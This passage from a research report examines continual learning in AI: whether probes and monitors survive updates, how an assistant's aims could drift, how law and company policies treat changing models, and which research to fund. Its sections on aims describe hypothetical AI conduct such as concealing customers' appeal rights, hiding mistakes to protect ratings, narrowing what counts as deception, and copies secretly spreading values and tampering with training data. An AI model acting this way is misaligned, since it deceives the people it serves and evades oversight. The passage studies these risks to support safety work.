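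A more serious objection is that a mechanism may persist but stop affecting what the model does. For example, a model might keep its refusal features but stop recognising some harmful requests, so those requests no longer activate the features. Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments show that a model can contain information that its behaviour doesn't reflect. In one test, a small model called Pythia-1.4B often named the wrong task, but in 95% of those failures a probe could find the right one in its activations. In another, the accuracy of the model undergoing reinforcement learning fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps, while refitted probes showed no clear decline.

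Those experiments concern memory for paired names and tasks, so they don't show how often refusal would fail in this way. They do show that finding information inside a model is not enough to establish that the model uses it. A better check would intervene on the mechanism, as Goel and colleagues did when they suppressed the refusal feature and accuracy recovered. A developer could repeat that intervention after each update. If it no longer changes the model's answers, the mechanism has probably lost its influence, even if the feature looks the same.

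This takes more work than inspecting 50 features, because the model has to answer a set of prompts with and without the intervention. The developer must also choose the prompts, which brings back part of the problem that Barez hoped to avoid. Structural checks are therefore more promising as an addition to behavioural tests than as a replacement. Developers could use them to decide which safeguards to test first after an update, and to help explain failures that the tests find.

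### Turning activations into text

AI companies have recently put less effort into the complete circuit maps that Barez's proposal would ideally use. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

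Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes it riskier to rely on monitors that read only a model's words. Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate activations into text, and some of its production monitors now build on them. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

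*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. It has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. One converts an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic used the tool when testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

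Such a tool would probably need refitting after large changes to the weights, because both parts learn from the activations of one model. An outdated translator could produce a fluent, plausible description that is false, whereas an outdated probe gives a wrong score. If the second part can no longer reconstruct the activations well, the tool no longer suits the model. Good reconstruction is weaker evidence that the tool still works, because the training does not directly reward true descriptions.

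Retraining two copies of a large model every five hours would be expensive. A developer might instead use Duan's method to convert the new activations into the old arrangement before translating them, but Duan tested it only on probes. The developer could also use a simpler tool such as the Jacobian lens, which calculates the average effect of small changes in a layer's activations on the model's output and uses it to read out concepts. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that still needs only one linear map for each layer. Recalculating those maps should be much easier than retraining a translator, although an investigator learns less from a list of concepts than from a written explanation.

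### When only the notes change

Text-based learning does not change the weights, so a probe or dictionary is still used on the model it was fitted to. But notes and skill files can produce activations unlike any in the data used to fit the tool. Tsatsos found that, with no change to the weights, a threshold that caught 90% of harmful requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in another collection. Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes for predicting correct mathematics solutions had an average AUC of 0.779 on problems like those in their training data and 0.630 on a different set.

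An assistant with months of notes may differ from its first day at least as much as those collections differ from each other. Developers could reduce the problem by using activations from assistants whose memories are already full to fit probes and set thresholds. Fixed weights also allow a cleaner comparison than weight-based learning does, because a developer can give the assistant the same request with and without its notes and attribute any consistent difference in the activations to the notes. The right threshold may still vary between customers, since a hospital's notes could cause a probe that works well for a software company to flag ordinary requests.

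## Could a system's aims change as it learns?

A system that keeps learning could come to pursue outcomes its developer never intended. Its work might reward conduct the developer would not have chosen. It might think about its own goals and keep the conclusions, or its concepts might change so that an old rule covers different cases. Values might spread from one copy to another. Experiments give some support to the concern about rewards, but the other possibilities rest mostly on argument. Lasting memory could also make bad aims easier to find and correct.

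### Habits, strategies and aims

A system whose behaviour gets worse may only have become less cautious, so the change does not prove that it has a new aim. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) distinguishes between values, goals and strategies. Values are what an agent finds desirable in itself, such as honesty, and goals are outcomes that put those values into effect. Strategies are ways of reaching goals, and an agent usually drops a strategy that no longer works. Ngo doubts that anyone can cleanly separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means.

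Removing the reward for a behavior can help show whether it is a strategy, a habit or an aim. An assistant might hide its mistakes because reports of mistakes lower its ratings. If the company stops rating it and the assistant starts to report mistakes, hiding them was only a strategy for getting better ratings. A habit might last a little longer. But if the assistant keeps finding new ways to hide mistakes after the ratings end, hiding them has become an aim or serves another aim that nobody has identified.

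### What the job rewards

A system that learns while it works is in effect trained to do well at its job, and the job may reward bad conduct. Jobs can change people this way too. Lawyers who must bill many hours can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others.

A hypothetical assistant settles claims for an insurance company. Its developer trained it to be honest, help customers and follow the company's instructions. The company gives it high ratings for claims that close quickly and without complaints. The assistant learns that customers accept the first offer sooner if they don't hear about their right to appeal. After some months it rarely mentions appeals, although every statement it makes is accurate and nobody told it to conceal anything.

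Shao and colleagues' refund-granting agent makes this much plausible, but it doesn't show whether such a system has a new aim or only a new strategy. Ngo describes one way a strategy could become an aim, called value concretization. Suppose an AI that values acquiring resources trains in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn it just as much reward as valuing resources in general, and if valuing money is also simpler, it may replace the broader value. Similarly, the claims assistant's aim of helping customers could narrow to closing their claims.

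Concretization could also make a system safer. A model that behaves well only to gain power later earns the same reward as one that values good behaviour for its own sake. If the hidden aim of gaining power rarely affects what the model does, further training might remove it as a useless complication.

A developer could counter the effect of a job's rewards on a system's aims by repeating some character training with each round of updates, or by limiting the updates. Researchers could test whether those rewards do change a system's aims by putting copies of one system into jobs that reward different conduct, then moving them all to a setting where none of that conduct is rewarded. If the copies still pursued different outcomes there, that would be evidence that their aims had changed, but it would be evidence against this if the differences faded or a little character training removed them.

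### Reflection that lasts

Suppose a customer asks the claims assistant whether she can challenge its offer. The honest answer is a plain yes, but a vague answer would settle the claim faster. The assistant reasons that honesty, helpfulness and speed all have the same purpose, to leave customers content, and it saves this conclusion. From then on, it treats honesty as a means to that end and is honest only when it expects this to leave the customer content.

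Ngo uses the term value systematization for the process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which treats many moral intuitions as ways of promoting welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for itself may become a utilitarian and start to lie whenever it seems useful. The process balances simplicity against preserving existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism.

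*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), by Seth Herd, who writes about the alignment of AI agents, suggests why an AI might question its goals. An agent on a long task has to keep asking why it is doing something. For instance, after sorting product reviews into real and fake, it must recall that the user wanted to know whether the product was any good. The same habit could lead it to ask why it does what users want. Training leaves the answer implicit in the weights, so the agent might reach any of several conclusions. It might decide that its purpose is to follow its users' instructions, or that it merely acts on whatever suggestions appear in its context window and could supply its own.

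Reinforcement learning discourages agents from abandoning a task halfway, but Herd doubts that this will be enough. Once a model stops switching goals during training, there are no more failures to penalise, so training weakens the tendency only enough to prevent switching in those settings. The model might still switch goals in deployment if it encounters a stronger incentive to do so.

If an agent has a memory, even rare reflection on its goals is important. Suppose it rethinks its basic goals in one session out of 100,000, and a company runs 300 sessions a day. The chance that this happens at least once in a year is about 67%. Without a memory, the rethinking affects only that session, but if the agent saves its conclusion where every later session will read it, the conclusion could affect all of them.

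A commenter on Ngo's essay objected that an agent has no reason to replace its values with a principle that summarises them, since it could use the summary for quick decisions and keep checking the results against what it really cares about. Ngo replied that a broader principle can settle cases where the original values often give no answer, either because they conflict or because they are unclear, for example about what counts as lying. Another commenter thought that an agent could add an exception for each hard case, as chess experts do when they refine their rules, so its values would become more detailed instead of simpler. Ngo expects early AGI to be more conservative than people, because large networks have less need to simplify, but he accepts that his account is very speculative.

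Reflection can also improve values. People have reasoned their way from concern for those around them to concern for strangers and animals. The claims assistant might instead have concluded that customers would object if they knew what it was leaving out, and started telling everyone about appeals. Good character training would make that conclusion more likely. Herd agrees that a well-behaved model will lean towards good goals, but he trusts this tendency less in a model than in a person, whose social instincts keep working however much the person reasons.

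In the small survey of AI safety researchers, eight of nine respondents expected continually learning agents based on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this reflection to cause significant drift in early transformative agents. Many people who expect reflection therefore don't assume that it will do much damage.

As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment that directly tested what happens when a model reasons about its main goals. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues, which examined whether GPT-4-generation models could move sensibly from a subgoal to the goal behind it. In an informal session with Herd, Claude Opus 4.1 came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals, but a single conversation is weak evidence.

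A better experiment would give agents conflicting values and let only some of the agents save their conclusions about the conflict. If those agents later sacrificed one value to another in unrelated situations, and the rest did not, that would be evidence that a system's aims can change this way. It would be evidence against this if the agents only added exceptions to their values, or if their conclusions had no effect on later choices. If agents store what they learn as text, an overseer could read the conclusions and delete a bad one before the next session.

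### Old rules, new concepts

A system's conduct can change even if it keeps following the same rule. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Herd imagines an agent whose developer trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. The agent then concludes that some animals or AI systems are people, and so applies the rule to far more beings. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche makes a similar point about "deception" and "harm". A model may reliably refuse a request when it is released, then comply after it learns to see the same request as something else.

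Chan connects the problem of aligning changing models to the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, in which changing one belief can require changing others. If concepts are connected this way, it would be hard to let a system learn freely about the world while keeping a few moral concepts fixed, because those concepts depend on the others.

After handling thousands of claims, the insurance assistant may come to classify a statement as deceptive only if it is false and leaves a customer unhappy, so that leaving out the right to appeal no longer counts. It would still follow its rule against deceiving customers, as it now understands it, and would truthfully say so if an evaluator asked. The evaluator would learn more by giving it a hundred borderline cases and asking which are deceptive.

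Text-based learning is enough for some of these changes. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes objects to relying on notes in fields full of new ideas, but Herd's agent needs no new ideas. It already has the concepts of a person and an AI system, and a one-line note could lead it to count AI systems as people. An overseer could read that note. Weight-based learning could also produce concepts that people have no words for, which would be much harder to notice.

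Sometimes the developer's intention doesn't cover the new case. Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) illustrates this with a fictional designer who creates human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex. When she returns today, she finds people eating ice cream and using contraception. Byrnes asks how she would feel if people replaced their DNA with a different molecule so that they couldn't get cancer. She might be delighted or horrified, and her original design doesn't settle which.

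Byrnes also presents an opposing argument, which he attributes to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, that it is usually easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. For example, most people don't know how to make a super-plague but are firmly against making one. An AI that has learned human preferences could therefore apply them to things that nobody can do yet, and ask when it is unsure. Byrnes replies that this works only if the AI stays motivated to respect those preferences as its ideas and options repeatedly change.

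He adds that the world does not correct bad aims the way it corrects false beliefs. If the claims assistant underestimates the cost of a repair, the garage's bill will reveal the error. But if its idea of deception becomes too narrow, the customers it misleads may never find out, and then nothing in its experience would correct that idea. People can correct it, but only if they look for the problem.

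Evaluators could test whether a system's concepts are changing by giving it the same borderline cases every month. If its judgements and conduct shifted together while its account of its rules stayed the same, that would suggest that changes in its concepts were changing its aims. Stable judgements would be evidence against this. If the judgements moved closer to those of well-informed people, the concepts would have changed, but probably for the better.

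### Can a system bind its later self?

Steven Byrnes expects the most capable AI to resemble the brain, which has no separate stages of training and use. Suppose such a system believes that demand falls when prices rise, and then reads that many studies find no job losses after a minimum wage increase. It works out a subtler view that fits both, and builds on that view from then on. The same process would occur whether the system met the conflict in its first month or after years of work. A language model would change its weights if it met the conflict in training, but only its temporary activations if it met the conflict in use.

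If a system never stops learning, it has no finished version whose good intentions a developer can simply preserve. Byrnes compares the system to a newly elected president who sincerely wants to avoid corruption. She can give an honest accountant access to her bank accounts and meet regularly with a sensible friend, but she cannot reliably control what she will want in five years. An AI that is trying to be helpful today may also be unable to reliably control what it will want later.

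Unlike the president, a developer can keep a copy of the earlier system and give it a veto over some of the later system's decisions. Byrnes thinks this might be a good idea, but points out that the later system could trick the earlier one. The later system might also have changed for the better, in which case the veto would hold it back.

Byrnes's more pessimistic conclusions are about a future kind of AI that differs from present systems, so they don't apply directly to today's products. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) predicts that this future AI will be ruthless and deceptive unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough. The problem of binding a later self is more general, and would also affect a language model that could learn enough from its work to revise its aims.

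Some agents might try to keep their own goals from changing. An agent with several open-ended goals can't pursue them all with full effort, and it may realise that a later change of mind could ruin its progress on any of them. Herd thinks this would give it a reason to decide which goals matter most and protect them. He once hoped such an agent would protect the good goals its developer had given it. He now thinks it would be more likely to re-examine them first, and might then lock in a bad interpretation of them. By January 2026 he had become somewhat more optimistic about aligning models that keep learning, but still not very optimistic.

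### Values that spread between copies

The changes so far could happen in a single copy of a system. Alex Mallen argues that some values would also be good at spreading to other copies, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025). His argument relies on five premises:

1. Copies of a system share a lasting memory or weight updates, so one copy can influence later ones.
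2. A few copies come to hold values that concern the long term and lead them to seek influence.
3. These values give a copy a reason to make later copies share them, which most other values do not.
4. Some later copies adopt the values they encounter.
5. Many values of this kind are dangerous.

If all five are true, a dangerous value that was very rare at release could become common. In Mallen's example, an AI occasionally notices that it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually responds in some trivial way, but now and then it leaves a note for later copies in a memory that people can't read. The concern gradually grows until the copies secretly tamper with the training data for future models.

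The argument gives a reason to expect influence-seeking values to spread better than others, but they might still spread poorly. Suppose 100 copies hold such a value, and each passes it on to an average of 1.2 copies in the next round. After 20 rounds, about 3,800 copies hold it. If the average is only 0.8, about one copy does. The outcome depends on how easily later copies change their values, and good character training could make them resist such changes.

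In May 2025, Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. There is now some evidence for parts of the argument. Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that persuaded users to post prompts online for bringing out the same persona in other chats. This fits the third premise, although the personas relied on people to spread the prompts. The Anthropic agents that stopped work after one wrote about its discomfort in a shared notepad fit the first and fourth premises, but that agent may not have been trying to persuade the others.

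Readable memories help overseers notice such a spread, but if everything that distinguishes an agent is in a few text files, the agent could reproduce itself elsewhere by copying them, without stealing any weights. Mallen suggests keeping several separate memories, resetting them from time to time, and using a monitor that can't read the shared memory and so can't pick up values from it. But such a monitor might lack the context to recognise a bad action.

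Researchers could test Mallen's argument with harmless preferences. They could give a few copies a long-term preference, such as wanting future software to use a particular colour scheme, and give others a preference about only the current task. If the argument is right, the long-term preference will spread further. The argument would be much more worrying if each copy passed the preference on to more than one other, and less worrying if the preference died out even when copies tried to spread it.

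### How learning could help alignment

If a company discovers that its claims assistant has stopped mentioning appeals, continual learning could make the fault quicker to fix. Developers now often respond to such failures by adding a line to the model's instructions. A system that learns could instead practise the kind of case it got wrong and retain the lesson, which might carry over to new situations better than an added instruction would. It is not yet clear whether methods that teach skills well will teach values equally well.

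Overseers can also monitor an agent's memory. Its notes can show what it has concluded over many sessions, whereas its reasoning on one task may cover only that task. Its choices about what to save may even be better evidence of its values than its statements about them, though an agent that knew people were reading its notes might write them with that in mind.

Finally, lasting memory could improve a system's reports about itself. Developers often remove a model's earlier reasoning from its context window, so the model may be guessing when it explains a past decision. With a detailed record, the claims assistant could give its actual reason for not telling a customer about her right to appeal, provided it was honest. Even then, it might report that it had deceived nobody, because its idea of deception had narrowed. An auditor could check that report against the record of what it had told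 her.

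## How do laws and company safety policies treat a model that changes?

The US medical device regulator lets a manufacturer plan changes in advance and then make them without separate approval for each one. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems. Rules for the most advanced general-purpose models mostly require new tests or reports after a large change, so they could fail to cover a model that changes slightly every few hours.

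Suppose a developer updates a model's weights every five hours, about as often as Cursor does, using its users' reactions. The rules that apply depend on whether the developer sells the model to read lung scans, rank job applicants or serve as a general assistant.

### Medical devices

By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a manufacturer usually needs new approval for a significant change. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. In the plan, the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer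 can make those changes without applying again.

Regulators call an algorithm locked if it always gives the same result for the same input, and adaptive if it keeps learning in use. The FDA treats this as a matter of degree. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The 2024 version describes devices ranging from "primarily 'locked'" ones, which change once a year or less, to ones that adapt continuously. The agency uses "continuous learning" for changes to a model that software implements automatically. By that definition, a five-hour update cycle is continuous learning only if no person has to approve each update.

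A plan has three parts. The first lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how often it will make them, and whether all devices will change in the same way or each hospital's will adapt separately. The second is a protocol for making and checking the changes. It covers the new data, the retraining method, the tests each version must pass, and how users will learn about the update. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

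The manufacturer of the lung-scan model might plan to retrain it on new scans from the same kinds of scanner. The manufacturer would have to set the required accuracy in advance and test the retrained model on scans it had never trained on. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a plan to "improve with experience" would be too vague.

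The manufacturer would probably need new approval for a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, or for a planned change that it doesn't carry out as the plan describes. It would generally need approval to alter the plan too. The plan can't change the device's intended use, so it couldn't cover a scan-reading model that learned to recommend treatments as well. If the manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA can treat the device as illegal to sell and may seize it or seek a court order.

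The law also limits gradual drift. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A changed version can be used as the comparison for later devices only after it has passed its own review.

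Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, shows how a plan works in practice. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients. Fibresolve is a locked device, so it did not learn from each new patient, and the update was a single, carefully tested replacement.

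Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* looked at 34 radiology devices with plans and found that their public summaries didn't describe continuous monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. The manufacturers may have given the FDA more detail in private.

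There seems to be no published count of authorised devices that learn continuously, but Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that AI devices on the market are generally locked. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's regulator does not allow adaptive learning while a device is in use. It also requires the manufacturer to apply again if retraining on new data changes performance by a statistically significant amount, even if the device has improved.

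### Could a plan cover an update every five hours?

US rules would prevent the lung-scan model's manufacturer from releasing significant updates without either a plan or new approvals. A single plan could in principle cover every update. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them and discuss them with the agency early.

Getting evidence is the harder problem, because a doctor's reaction to a reading does not confirm the diagnosis. If a doctor accepts a mistaken reading, the model may learn to repeat it, and the correct diagnosis may not be known for weeks. The manufacturer would need a steady supply of confirmed cases to test each new version, and five hours may not provide enough.

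Afdideh and colleagues built software that decides whether to release a retrained medical model, and tested how well it could tell one hospital's patients from another's. At its preset threshold, it needed batches of at least 500 patients to detect the difference every time. A hospital with 100 suitable patients a day would take five days to collect that many, and by then the model would have changed 24 times. A manufacturer could pool data from many hospitals, but might then miss a problem that affected only one.

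The software also compares each new version with a fixed reference. In one test, an updated model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, detected 70.2% of cases. This was above the minimum of 66%, but the original model had detected 72.3%, and the software allowed a loss of only 1.5 percentage points, so it sent the new version to doctors for review. Regulators could ask for a similar check on any model that changes often, though the thresholds in this study were only illustrative.

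Problems that get past such checks may stay hidden. According to Afdideh and colleagues, the FDA's database of harmful incidents can't capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because a decline is not in itself a reportable event. A plan for frequent updates would therefore need to include its own monitoring after release.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has covered learning after release from the start. It defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, shows that this phrase remains. The European Commission's *Recital 12* page describes adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. Because of the word "may", the definition also includes systems that don't learn after release. Learning after release does not by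 itself make a system high-risk.

Many of the Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for ranking job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

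According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Lawmakers amended Article 43 in July 2026, but Afdideh and colleagues still described this exemption in October.

Suppose the provider of the job-ranking model plans to retrain it every five hours on recruiters' choices. If the documentation sets limits on accuracy and on differences between groups of applicants, updates within those limits need no new assessment. But the provider might write only that the model will adapt to recruiters' preferences, which could cover almost any change. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. For job-ranking systems,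 the provider also does the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the description first. The lack of outside approval is a large gap compared with the FDA's approach, in which the agency reviews each plan.

Even if the exemption covers a planned update, the provider could still break the law if the update makes its model discriminate, because a high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life.

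The Act also covers feedback loops, a danger specific to learning systems. If the model ranks applicants from a certain school low, recruiters may never interview them. The next round of training then contains no evidence that those applicants would have done well, and may lower their ranks further. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This rule fits the five-hour cycle well because it concerns how the model learns, whatever the size of any one update.

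Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release, which the Act's recitals, in the AI Act Explorer, describe as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. However, none of these high-risk rules applied in December 2026. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason. The delay gives the EU time to specify how precise a plan for learning must be.

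### General-purpose models in the EU

If the developer sells the model as a general assistant, different EU rules apply. The rules for the most powerful models come with a code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to report to the EU's AI Office on a model's risks and why they are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe this justification no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must update the report before releasing the changed model. Signatories also normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

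The code would apply to a five-hour update that made the model much better at cyberattacks, if the company noticed the improvement. It is less clear when a series of small changes becomes material. If none did, the six-month update might be the first to account for about 876 new versions. A company that measured its model's total drift would also find grounds for an update sooner than one that did not, which discourages companies from measuring drift unless regulators require it.

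Customers' own copies are harder to classify. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A customer's copy that learned from office work would almost never reach that threshold, even if its behaviour changed a lot.

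### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical test for "substantially modified", but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a change is large enough to require a new report.

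For a company of that size, how the five-hour cycle is treated therefore depends largely on the company's own definition. As with drift limits, small changes are counted together only if the company compares the current model with the last one it reported on. Californian regulators could require that comparison.

Learning could also bring a smaller model under the law without any obvious event. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 10²² for each update, the model would reach the 10²⁶ threshold after 1,000 updates, or about seven months. The law counts computing that the developer applies, so it is unclear how to count training that customers run on their own copies.

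New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. If the act relies on the same idea of a substantially modified model, it will have the same difficulty with many small updates.

Saved notes fit these state laws even less well, because they use almost no training computation and leave the model itself unchanged. In the EU, a substantial modification is a change to an AI system, and the system may include its memory, so the high-risk rules could cover an assistant whose notes had altered its behaviour. It is uncertain whether note-taking also counts as "self-learning". The question has had little chance to arise under US device law, because the FDA appears not to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026.

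### Company safety policies

The leading AI companies' own policies also set conditions for repeating safety tests. The companies revise them often, but earlier versions show the main approaches. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in a model's effective computing power, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after a sixfold increase in effective computing power or three months of progress in fine-tuning.

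Conditions based on elapsed time suit a learning model better than those based on computing power, because they eventually catch a long series of small updates. But a model updated every five hours goes through about 440 versions in three months, and a harmful change could occur in any of them. These conditions were also written with gains in ability in mind, so a model might become less honest without triggering a test.

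OpenAI's April 2025 framework added conditions that depend on how people use a model. It covered significant changes in deployment, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major features, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied. It also covered small updates that brought an unexpectedly large gain in ability. Launching a memory feature could meet the first condition. The gradual growth of the memory stored for one customer meets it less clearly, because OpenAI would not have changed anything itself.

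Anthropic's newer approach is to repeat its risk analysis when a training run could plausibly change the result. This would suit the five-hour model better than a computing-power threshold, because it also covers changes in character.

### Should lawmakers prepare now?

Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that lawmakers should consider such models before they arrive. Many AI rules treat a model as a finished product. If each user's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users, and the computing power used in the original training will be a weaker indicator of what any one copy can do.

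He also thinks continual learning would make it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. Suppose an AI company trains a model not to discriminate, a software firm adapts it for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. Of the three, the agent probably knows least about how to prevent this. At present, the companies that know most about a model usually control what it learns. Continual learning could take that control away from them, which would also weaken laws that regulate a developer's practices instead of its models.

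The main counterargument is that rules written before a technology exists may fit it badly. Wilf-Townsend himself calls predictions about continual learning speculative and accepts that it may be harmless or never arrive. Lawmakers don't yet know whether personal copies will run on AI companies' servers or on users' own computers. A duty to monitor every copy would be practical on company servers but very difficult on users' computers, and it could threaten users' privacy in both cases.

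Experience with medical devices supports a middle course. The FDA proposed change plans partly for devices that learn from use, and those devices have mostly not appeared. The plans are still useful for ordinary updates such as Fibresolve's, because the rules apply to changes to a device however they are made. The EU's exemption is more of a cautionary example, because it explicitly includes systems that continue to learn but doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe their changes.

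Lawmakers could start with rules that would be useful even if models never learn continuously, such as requiring developers to measure how much a model has changed since its last fully tested version and to record each update. Both rules would suit current practice, because developers already retrain models often. Rules about who is liable for a personal copy of a model depend much more on how companies build and host such copies, so lawmakers have more reason to wait before writing them.

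## Which safety research would keep its value if AI systems began to learn continuously?

Research on stable character, the side effects of training and readable memory would be useful whether or not models begin to learn through their weights. Developers already retrain models often and let agents keep notes, which raises milder versions of the same problems. Other work, such as limiting how far a learning model can change from its tested version, would be useful mainly if models do begin to learn this way. Nobody can predict well whether they will, so funders have reason to support both kinds of research.

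### Choosing research for two futures

Hedging means choosing work by its value in both futures instead of betting on the likelier one. Suppose project A improves tests for frozen models. It is worth 10 if weights stay fixed after release and 2 if they do not. Project B develops safeguards for models that keep learning, and is worth 4 and 8. If *p* is the chance of the shift, the expected values are

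A: 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 10 − 8*p*

B: 4(1 − *p*) + 8*p* = 4 + 4*p*

Projects A and B are each worth 6 at *p* = 0.5. A is the better choice when *p* is lower, and B is when it is higher.

With these numbers, splitting the money never has a higher expected value than backing the better project. The case for a mixture comes from diminishing returns, because the first few researchers on a problem usually achieve more per person than the next hundred. Suppose each project's value grows with the square root of its share of the budget, so that a quarter of the money buys half the value. The best share for A is then

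(10 − 8*p*)² / [(10 − 8*p*)² + (4 + 4*p*)²]

| Chance of the shift | Best share for A | Expected value of the best mixture | Expected value of the better project alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 30% | 68% | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 70% | 30% | 8.1 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 12% | 8.1 | 7.6 |

A mixture also reduces the loss from a bad forecast, which matters when safety researchers' estimates differ by as much as 70 percentage points. Suppose a funder estimates the chance at 30% when the right estimate is 70%. With the mixture chosen for 30%, the funder gets 7.5 instead of 8.1, a loss of 8%. Putting everything into A instead of B would lose 35%.

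Some projects may avoid the dilemma. If project C is worth 7 in both futures, it is the best single choice whenever the chance of the shift is between 37.5% and 75%. Two funders who put the chance at 40% and 70% would disagree about whether A or B is better, but both would choose C.

The value of real projects is much harder to estimate, so the table below compares six research programmes by what they assume and which of their results would still be useful if AI systems began to learn continuously.

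| Programme | Main assumption | What it would deliver | What remains if weights stay frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated character training | A small amount can undo recent drift | Stable values in a changing model | Better character in ordinary releases |
| Research on how training generalises | Small experiments reveal general patterns | Warnings about harmful training data | The same warnings for developers' own training |
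| Model organisms (models built to show a fault) with conflicting goals | Artificial conflicts resemble natural ones | Evidence on when aims change | Evidence on agents that save their conclusions as notes |
| Readable and faithful memory | Agents act on what they write down | Lessons that people can check and delete | Almost everything, since agents already keep notes |
| Bounded weight-based learning | Distance from the tested version indicates danger | A limit on drift | Safer fine-tuning |
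| Theory of self-modifying agents | An agent can reason precisely about its successor | Conditions under which aims survive | Insight into AI that designs other AI |

### Character training between updates

Character training usually starts from a constitution, a document that describes the character a developer wants. According to *A list of research directions in character training*, the first openly published method (Maiya et al., 2025) has two stages. In the first, a stronger model answers questions with the constitution in its context window, and the student model learns to answer the same way. In the second, the student trains on its own reflections about the constitution and on ten-turn conversations about it between two copies of itself.

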